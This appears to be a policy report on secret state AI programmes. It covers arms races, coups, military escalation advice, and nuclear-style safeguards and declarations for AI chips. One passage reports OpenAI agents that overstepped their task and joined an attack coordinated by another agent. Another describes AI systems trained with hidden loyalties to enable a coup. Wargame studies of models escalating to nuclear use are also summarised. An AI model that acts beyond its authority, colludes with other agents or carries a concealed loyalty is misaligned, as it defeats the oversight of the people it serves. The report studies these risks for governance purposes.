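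Knowing the training compute would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a filing would have shown only that the company had another large model. In a secret state programme, a cleared inspector could at least learn from a compute figure that there was a model to examine, but would still need the agents' transcripts to find the warning signs.

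### Racing against a hidden programme

A secret programme can lead a rival to start or speed up its own. The rival's intelligence services see a new building, a large purchase of chips or scientists who have stopped publishing, but not the results. Underestimating an enemy seems more dangerous than overestimating it, so they assume the programme is going well. Their government spends more and may cut safety testing to save time. The first state then sees this and does the same.

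The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission had found evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, US intelligence put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. By then the United States had accelerated its own missile programme.

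Intelligence services also underestimate secret programmes. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came, and Western governments missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Secrecy leads to both overestimates and underestimates, but the overestimates drive a race.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Supporters of such a project mainly argue that companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies and that the country that comes second may never catch up. The order that created the Genesis Mission also invokes the Manhattan Project, but the mission publicises its computers and most of its work is civilian.

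Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bid for dominance through superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would provoke rivals into stopping it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja likewise predict that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would hold back from trying to dominate the others because it would expect this response.

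Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* summarises objections from the research organisations MIRI, RAND and IAPS. These critics doubt that states can observe one another's progress well enough or set clear limits, and they fear that sabotage would escalate. The nuclear comparison is also weak because a country with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait to be attacked before it retaliates, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is to success therefore has a reason to strike early.

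Supporters of the proposal reply that it describes a situation states are already in, and that it could provide a basis for cooperation and verification. Both would require states to reveal more about their projects, but the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to hide their data centres, which would make false alarms more likely. An accident could also cause a false alarm. If agents from a secret American laboratory had broken into a Chinese AI company, Beijing could easily have concluded that the sabotage had begun.

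A reliable figure for training compute would help more with this risk than with loss of control. In the earlier example of an unexplained 30-megawatt building, analysts could only estimate the compute used in a month's training to within a tenfold range. A rival government that prepared for the top of that range might be racing to match a training run that was actually one-tenth as large. A declared figure could correct the overestimate, but only if the rival could check it.

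Even a true figure could make the race worse if it showed that the other side was ahead. In October 1961 the United States announced that it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Some historians think this contributed to Khrushchev's decision to place missiles in Cuba the following year.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. Repressive governments also depend on the cooperation of police, soldiers and officials.

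Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. A leader, or a small group inside a government or company, would first gain control of AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials, then make those systems loyal to them, either openly or through hidden training. Once the armed forces and ministries depended on these systems, the leader or group would no longer need the people who might have refused.

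Secrecy makes several steps toward a coup easier. Fewer people can test a classified model for a hidden loyalty, and a legislature or court cannot object to a system it does not know exists. A group with exclusive access to the most capable models could also use them to plan the coup.

The argument assumes that AI will become reliable enough to replace people in physical work as well as in offices. Armies have drones, but few machines that could occupy a city. The argument also assumes that the group's opponents lack comparable AI and that the systems will obey. The OpenAI agents are mixed evidence on obedience. Hundreds of them followed one coordinating agent's plan for work that no human had assigned, and some joined the attack after noting that it was outside their task. This shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate on something forbidden. But they were disobeying their developer,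 so people planning a coup could not be sure of controlling such agents either.

Supporters of state development can argue that a private company could also build a hidden loyalty into its models, and that a government programme at least answers to elected leaders and courts. That is a good reply if those leaders and courts can have the model inspected, but they would also need to consider how it responds to unlawful orders. A model's trained refusal is the closest equivalent to a soldier's refusal, and the Washington appeals court has allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier whose model has such refusals. Training a model never to refuse lawful orders could remove its refusals of unlawful ones.

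Training compute is a poor guide to this risk because a developer could instil loyalty through fine-tuning. The compute needed to run the systems is only slightly more informative. Suppose an AI official uses 100 billion parameters for each token and processes 50 tokens a second:

2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP per second

An H100 running at 10% utilisation, which allows for the lower efficiency of generating text, delivers 10^14 FLOP per second. That is enough to run ten such officials, and a machine the size of El Capitan could run about 440,000. An inventory of state computers would show which agencies had this capacity, but not whose orders the AI systems followed.

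### Escalation through military advice

A military can also make war more likely by using a model it did not train. In a crisis, an officer might ask a model to summarise reports and suggest responses. If the model tends to recommend force and the officer has little time, the officer may give the most aggressive options more attention than they deserve. A rival using similar tools may respond in the same way. Using a model like this requires only inference compute, the processing power used to run a finished model.

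Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Models could still influence the advice those people receive. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions, which could have both stabilising and destabilising effects.

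*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports alarming results from an experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

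At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, the conflict reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. (Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures than Payne's paper.) No model chose to make concessions or withdraw. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which the accident rule then escalated.

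In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. A test without time pressure could therefore make a model seem much safer than it would be in a crisis.

Jensen and his colleagues used a simpler test and collected far more responses. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, in many versions, and asked each to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, but every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

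The answers were also inconsistent. Each model received every prompt five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (about 31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%), although Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences may reflect countries' real nuclear policies.

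Payne's 95% and Jensen's figure of under 2% measure different things. Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

This explains some of the gap, but not all of it. Payne's models also had an opponent and a contest to win.

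The AI players' goal may be the most important difference from Payne's design. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe three small tests they ran at Lawrence Livermore. In the first two, the AI players set their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the analysts told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each test only a few times. The AI players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference mattered.

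If they are right, Payne's results depend more on the game than on the models. That would be only partly reassuring, because a military adviser normally works towards a goal that someone else has set.

None of these studies compares the models with people facing the same scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) made that comparison, using 107 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that experiment as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but those models are now old.

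Militaries may be able to reduce a model's tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its interventions substantially reduced escalation in a simulated crisis. A model configured for military use might therefore behave better than the ordinary models in these experiments, or worse if its designers had removed refusals. Outsiders cannot check which is true of a classified system because they cannot test it.

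Training compute would reveal almost nothing about this risk. Payne's models generated about 780,000 words in the whole tournament, or roughly a million tokens. Even if they used a trillion parameters for each token, generating this text would take only about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at 35% utilisation could do that in about an hour and a half, not counting the compute needed to process the models' input.

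## How nuclear safeguards separate civilian from military material

Uranium and plutonium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so governments needed a way to oversee civilian nuclear work without opening their military programmes to foreign inspectors. They gave the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations. Its safeguards are the accounting and inspections it uses to check that states do not turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons. Several researchers have proposed a similar system for AI.

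The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

### Accounts, inspections and the "significant quantity"

The safeguards agreements of non-nuclear-weapon states follow a model text that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. The state declares its nuclear material, divides its facilities into accounting zones, and measures what enters, leaves and remains in each zone. Inspectors check these accounts against their own measurements and calculate any loss:

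missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy when it reports the unaccounted-for amount.

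At a very large plant, measurement error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

The IAEA bases the sensitivity of its inspections on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Inspectors try to visit often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits.

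Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is neither the minimum needed for a bomb nor a purely technical figure. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about who might build the weapon. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for the extra visits, so any proposal to change the figure becomes a political dispute.

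Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the state has to explain any loss of plutonium or other nuclear material.

### Military use that the treaty allows

The NPT bans non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives, but it does not ban every military use of nuclear material. For example, it does not ban using the material to fuel a submarine's reactor, because the reactor is not an explosive. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) defines diversion as use for a purpose that the relevant agreement prohibits.

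Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets out how a state can take nuclear material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use. The state must tell the IAEA what the activity is, confirm that it has not promised to use this particular material only for peaceful purposes, and commit not to make nuclear explosives from it. The state and the IAEA then agree, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful work.

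The state needs the IAEA's agreement on timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not need approval for the military activity itself or have to share classified information about it. It must still keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.

The nuclear-weapon states are not required to put all their civilian material under safeguards. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. These offers began partly as a concession to countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

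A voluntary offer does little to restrain a weapons programme, because the state decides what to list and can withdraw material. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the material it safeguarded in the five countries either had remained in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion does not cover what the states did with the withdrawn material.

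### India's separation plan

India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, so for decades most suppliers refused to sell it nuclear fuel or reactors. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones. In 2006 it published a plan to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under safeguards by 2014. The other eight would stay outside, as would its fast breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to lift their ban on trade with India.

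India separated its civilian and military nuclear facilities partly by location. It kept any facility within a larger site of strategic importance off the civilian list, even if the facility did no weapons work. India alone decides whether a future reactor is civilian.

One plant at Tarapur, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, fit neither category. India offered to accept safeguards there in "campaigns", meaning only while the plant was processing safeguarded fuel. Inspectors can check this arrangement by measuring the plutonium entering and leaving the plant during each campaign.

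Supporters of the deal emphasised that it would raise the share of India's nuclear power capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65%. Critics replied that every tonne of uranium India imported for its civilian reactors would free a tonne of its own scarce uranium for weapons. Both were right, because the plan let inspectors see more of the civilian programme without limiting the military one.

### Fuel for submarines

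No country has completed a paragraph 14 arrangement, although the clause is more than 50 years old. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now trying to complete one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*.

Under the AUKUS partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, Australia plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. The UK and the US fuel their own submarines with weapon-grade uranium. A reactor holding a hypothetical 200 kg of uranium-235 would contain eight significant quantities. In *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025), the UK government argues for the partners that the NPT permits transfers "at any enrichment level" if they respect safeguards. China opposes the programme and regularly has it put on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors.

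According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the agency and Australia still had to settle how much notice Australia would give, what inspectors could check before the fuel left safeguards, how long the arrangement would last and when safeguards would resume, all without exposing classified information. Inspectors had already visited a naval base and the planned construction site and collected environmental samples. The talks were still under way in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) from Australia's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna.

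In The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi described the main technical problem. A submarine may spend months at sea, and inspectors need a way to confirm that it returns with the same amount of uranium it left with. Australia's design should make this easier because the reactors will arrive as welded units. Inspectors could in principle check that a unit is intact without seeing the fuel inside, and nobody could remove the fuel without disabling the submarine.

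Brazil is a harder case because it enriches its own uranium, so the IAEA has to follow the material through Brazilian plants before it reaches the submarine. Brazil's agreement provides for "special procedures", which it is working out with the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection body, according to *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* from the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. They have time to settle these procedures. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행* reports that Brazil planned the submarine in 1979 and now hopes to finish it by 2037.

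South Korea wants to import uranium enriched to no more than 20% and make the fuel itself. It asked to begin formal talks in September 2026. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply the uranium if the consultations with the IAEA went badly. That condition gives South Korea a reason to cooperate with the IAEA that paragraph 14 alone would not.

The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna says the AUKUS partners reject the view that they are exploiting a loophole, because the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. The drafters did deliberately let nuclear material leave safeguards for this purpose, but they left nearly all the practical details to later negotiation, and the first agreement will influence the rest. InDepthNews warns that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage other countries, such as Japan, to consider nuclear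 submarines too.

### Attempts to reach military stocks

Paragraph 14 deals with civilian material that becomes military. Governments have also tried to bring existing military stocks into the open, with less success.

In 1997 nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed to publish annual figures for their civilian plutonium, along with any military plutonium they no longer needed. The IAEA circulates these declarations but does not verify them. China stopped after reporting its figures for 2016. Countries can also declare their civilian highly enriched uranium, but Hiroshima for Peace found that, of the countries it surveyed, only France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so in 2022.

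The United States went further in 1996 by publishing a history of its military plutonium. Its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find, or 350 significant quantities. Officials attributed most of the difference to poor measurements and undercounted waste in the early decades, and there is no evidence of theft. Even so, a government that publishes its military records after 50 years may be unable to prove that they are complete.

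The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, tried to let inspectors verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Engineers from the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed a detector to measure the plutonium inside a closed container. The equipment hid the measurements and showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the container held weapon-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. Engineers built prototypes and lawyers drafted a model agreement, but neither country ever submitted any material for verification under it.

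A treaty to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons has made even less progress. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993, to be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference acts only by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009, objecting that a ban on future production would leave India with a permanently larger stock. Most nuclear-weapon states want the treaty to exclude existing stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, two other arms control agreements, did require states to declare military holdings.

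### Accounting for chips

AI chips, like nuclear material, are very hard to make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield compares chips to enriched uranium and finds the chip supply chain more concentrated. Each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three. Inspectors could therefore learn how many advanced chips the industry makes, and perhaps how many each country receives.

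The comparison works less well once the chips are running. The table shows what inspectors can learn from the main nuclear methods and what they would learn by applying them to a data centre.

| Method | With nuclear material | With AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stock | How much the state holds | How many chips the state holds |
| Compare accounts over time | Whether any material is missing | Whether any chips are missing, but not what they computed |
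| Take samples from surfaces | Whether someone handled uranium or plutonium there, even years ago | Nothing about past training |
| Apply seals | Whether someone opened a container | Whether someone moved a chip or tampered with it |
| Measure behind an information barrier | Whether a container holds plutonium above an agreed mass | Whether a training run exceeded a limit, but only if a trusted device recorded it at the time |

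Making a bomb from civilian plutonium reduces a state's civilian stock, whereas training a military model in a civilian data centre diverts computing time and leaves the state with every chip. The operator can switch the chips from a weather model to a targeting model within minutes, and switch them back before inspectors arrive.

Chip time can be measured in the same way as plutonium. At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP equals about 330,000 chip-days. If regulators treated this as their significant quantity, they would have to check a civilian centre with 10,000 H100s at least every 33 days, and one with 100,000 at least every three days. They would also have to detect partial diversion. An operator that secretly used 5% of the larger centre would reach the threshold in 66 days, and the centre's electricity use might look normal.

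Even frequent inspections would not be enough for AI chips, because inspectors could not reconstruct what the chips had done between visits. Uranium is much harder to hide. In 2019, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse near Tehran even though its contents had apparently been removed before they took samples. Chips keep no comparable trace of their past use, and their owner can delete or falsify the logs. Under INFCIRC/153, accounting for nuclear material is the main safeguard and surveillance supplements it. For chips, surveillance would have to be the main safeguard, with a trusted device continuously recording their use.

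Even continuous recording would miss most military adaptation. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take only 14 chip-days, or two minutes on 10,000 H100s. If inspectors set the significant quantity that low, they would have to examine almost everything a data centre does. The model is even harder to account for than the computing time because, unlike plutonium, it can be copied, so an army can take a copy and leave the civilian version in place.

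The right quantity for AI would also keep changing, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, whereas physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. Belfield accepts that major algorithmic improvements, or methods for training across scattered sites, would weaken the case for his proposals. If Moore is right that funding makes the nuclear figure hard to revise, an AI figure that needed revising every year or two would cause constant disputes.

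Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they become obsolete within years. Belfield notes that this makes them hard to stockpile. Plutonium from the 1950s still works in a bomb, so a gap in old records can matter for centuries. A state declaring its military chips for the first time would not need complete records from decades ago. A dispute over existing stocks, like the one that helped block the fissile material treaty, would fade as the old chips lost their value.

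### Site lists, exits and inspections for AI

If compute rules listed whole facilities, as India does for its nuclear programme, inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of each computation. A state could declare certain data centres civilian and open them to inspection, while keeping others military. Moving thousands of chips from a civilian site to a military one would require lorries and leave chips missing from the inspectors' count. This is much easier to detect than a change in what the chips compute.

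A list of civilian sites would work badly for sites that do both civilian and military work. The supercomputer El Capitan is at a nuclear weapons laboratory, so a rule based on location, like India's, would exclude it even when it runs civilian science. Armies can also rent civilian data centres remotely, whereas they cannot use a civilian reactor's plutonium without first moving it. Inspecting a shared cluster only during its civilian work, as at Tarapur, would fail because inspectors could not check what the cluster had done between those periods.

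The critics' argument about India's uranium also applies to chips. If a defence ministry moves its payroll and logistics to a commercial cloud, it frees its own computers for training military models. Inspectors who saw only the civilian side would find nothing wrong.

An exit procedure like paragraph 14 would work better for chips than nuclear-style accounting does. Before moving chips from a civilian data centre to a military one, a government would tell an inspectorate their number, type and expected date of return, but would not have to reveal the mission. The inspectorate would learn the size of the military stock, which most governments do not now publish. But it could not confirm that the government had kept a promise about how it used the chips. A submarine reactor returned intact is evidence that nobody made a bomb from its fuel, but a chip returned intact is not evidence of what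 it was used to train.

The submarine talks also suggest that governments should agree early on the details of an exit. Australia announced its programme in 2021 and was still negotiating five years later. That delay is acceptable for submarines that will take decades to build, but a ministry can install a large cluster in months, and its chips might be obsolete before negotiators agreed how to account for them.

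The last practice worth borrowing is managed access, in which inspectors enter a sensitive site under conditions that protect its secrets. INFCIRC/153 already lets a state show the IAEA sensitive designs on its own premises instead of handing them over. For data centres, Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about what it was computing. Inspectors could then visit to check randomly chosen racks for tampering. This resembles the Trilateral Initiative's detector and may also go unused. That project produced working equipment, but no government was willing to use it.

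### An IAEA or NPT for AI

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. This restriction copies the NPT's rule that members may export nuclear material only to countries where safeguards apply.

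Belfield answers three objections to an IAEA for AI. One is that the main powers agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that governments already show considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. But agreeing on a danger is easier than agreeing to inspections: the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to produce its model agreement, and even that exempted the nuclear-weapon states.

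Others object that AI is intangible software. Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible, but points out that training one requires expensive machines and a lot of electricity. His answer is convincing for a company's largest training runs, but not for a downloaded model that an army adapts on 64 chips.

Another critic, Watson, argued in 2023 that the IAEA has "already failed" as a model, whereas Belfield considers it remarkably successful. The record partly supports both views. Inspectors have been good at accounting for the material that states declare, but they were much worse at finding what Iraq had hidden before the 1991 Gulf War, including secret work at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to find a classified data centre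 that its owner did not declare, and it could not sample for traces of AI work as nuclear inspectors sample for particles of nuclear material.

The Secure Chips Agreement would have the most influence over countries that import their chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A government that wanted new chips every few years would have a continuing reason to admit inspectors, much as South Korea does while it needs American uranium. Belfield acknowledges that such countries may resent this, as many countries resent the NPT's division between states that are allowed to have nuclear weapons and states that are not.

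The agreement would have little influence over the two countries with the largest AI industries. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the Pentagon would not worry about losing access. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with US allies and without China, which already faces export controls and is developing its own chips. Unless both governments chose to open their military data centres, they would offer only the civilian sites they liked, much as the nuclear-weapon states do.

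## Bringing state and military chips into international declarations

A government could tell other governments how many AI chips its armed forces have without letting anyone inspect them. No treaty requires such a declaration, but arms control treaties have required governments to declare other military stocks. Researchers have drafted rules that would do the same for chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and restrict much AI research. The authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this. But governments could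 adopt the rules on declaring chips without the rest, and the authors suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later.

### Designing a declaration

A declaration needs a unit that works for different types of chip. The MIRI draft uses the H100-equivalent, which it sets at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for an H100. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit gets the same score for both, so a government could not change its total by choosing which speed to report. The new US export rule on rented compute already counts in these units.

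The draft also covers hardware not designed for AI if its owner could effectively use it for AI. China's LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, would therefore probably count.

The treaty also has to set the size above which states must declare a cluster. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows what clusters of different sizes could do, and how easily Scher and colleagues think outsiders could find them.

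| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Training compute in 90 days at 35% utilisation | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | How easily outsiders could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 57 years | With great difficulty |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 33 days | Probably quite easily |
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 days | Easily |

A trigger of 1,000 chips would be reasonable if the aim is only to reveal computers that could train a large general-purpose model. A state with a cluster just under that size would need most of a year to reach the EU threshold. If the trigger were 10,000 chips, a state just under it would need about a month. No practical trigger would reveal the adaptation of existing models. Sixteen H100s, which even the MIRI draft leaves undeclared, could finish the one-billion-token fine-tuning run described earlier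 in a day.

A government might also split its chips into clusters just under the limit. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or share connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. A treaty could also require governments to declare their national total, including small clusters, so that the entries have to add up to that total.

Each entry in the draft's register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. A military register would also need to name the owner and the user, since the Pentagon rents part of its classified computing from companies. It could describe the chips' use in broad categories, such as simulation, training models and running trained models.

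An entry in a declaration would reveal more about some machines than others. El Capitan's site, owner, chip count and main purpose are already public. For Asgard, the French defence ministry's classified computer, an entry would replace press reports of about 1,000 chips with an official figure.

The draft requires an updated register every 90 days. If this were the only rule, a ministry that installed 10,000 H100s just after an update could perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP before it had to report them. To prevent this, the draft also requires 14 days' notice before chips move, and the treaty's technical body must approve each transfer. An army might agree to give notice, but it seems very unlikely to ask a foreign official for permission to move its computers.

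A defence ministry may care most about who receives its register. Under the MIRI draft, states send their registers to the technical body, which must pass everything to the United States and China without filtering it. India, for example, would in effect be giving Chinese intelligence a list of its military computers. Two rivals could instead exchange registers privately, or an international secretariat could keep the entries confidential and publish only national totals.

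### Which proposals cover military clusters

The MIRI draft covers state and military chips. Article V requires each state to ensure that "all covered chip clusters" within its jurisdiction "are located in facilities declared to the CTB", the technical body. Article IV requires reports on large training runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". A defence ministry could not avoid this reporting duty on the grounds that it is not a company, as it could under Executive Order 14110.

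As a concession to armies and intelligence agencies, Article VII allows more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, with "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". According to the commentary, militaries may want no monitoring at all, but someone must still verify that their computers are not doing prohibited work.

The draft is weaker on suspected secret sites. Inspecting one requires the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own military data centre. The phrase "within its jurisdiction" also leaves unclear whether the United States or Germany must declare an American cluster on a base in Germany, and each might expect the other to do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by referring to places under a state's "jurisdiction or control".

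*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The abstract neither names nor exempts military developers. If the treaty did cover them, a civilian institute would need the power to stop a defence ministry's training run, a power that no institute has today.

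Other proposals address military AI through their basic design. Among those that Scholefield and colleagues review, Robert Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* would have an international body certify countries' rules for civilian AI. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would allow training above 10^24 FLOP only at a single multinational institution. Taken literally, that would stop every national army from training such a model itself.

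A plan to ban or centralise frontier training has to include militaries, because otherwise governments could continue the AI race in military laboratories. A plan to make the AI industry safer is easier to negotiate because it can leave militaries out.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is closer to the industrial kind. It proposes an international agency built on domestic rules that would assure a government that "companies are not conducting unsafe, insecure or secret frontier training runs". That assurance does not cover what the government itself does. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, then add custody records and random audits. The registry could track a chip to a defence ministry if the ministry had to register it.

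Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies, at highly secure shared facilities. The partners would know about the joint training runs without having to declare them. They would learn about a member's separate military clusters only if the agreement required members to disclose them. Outsiders such as China would have more reason to worry about what the alliance was building.

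### Checking a declaration without seeing the work

Ansari rates monitoring methods on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The table uses his rating where he gives one.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips through the supply chain | Roughly how many chips a country should have | Feasible for new chips, according to Scher and colleagues; much harder for existing ones |
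| Observe power use and heat | Whether a large undeclared computer may exist | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI training |
| Classify workloads from power and network data | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it tries to deceive |
| Visit under managed access | Whether the declared chips are there | Established in arms control, but untried on military AI clusters |
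| Meter operations on the chip | How much computation the chip performed | Requires research and development |

In supply-chain counting, inspectors add the chips a country makes and imports, subtract those it exports or destroys, and compare the result with what it declares, all without having to enter a military site. Scher and colleagues would begin the count at the factories that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and follow each chip until it is installed. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, whose political status would complicate a treaty, but Scher and colleagues note that IAEA inspectors already work there under an arrangement with the United States.

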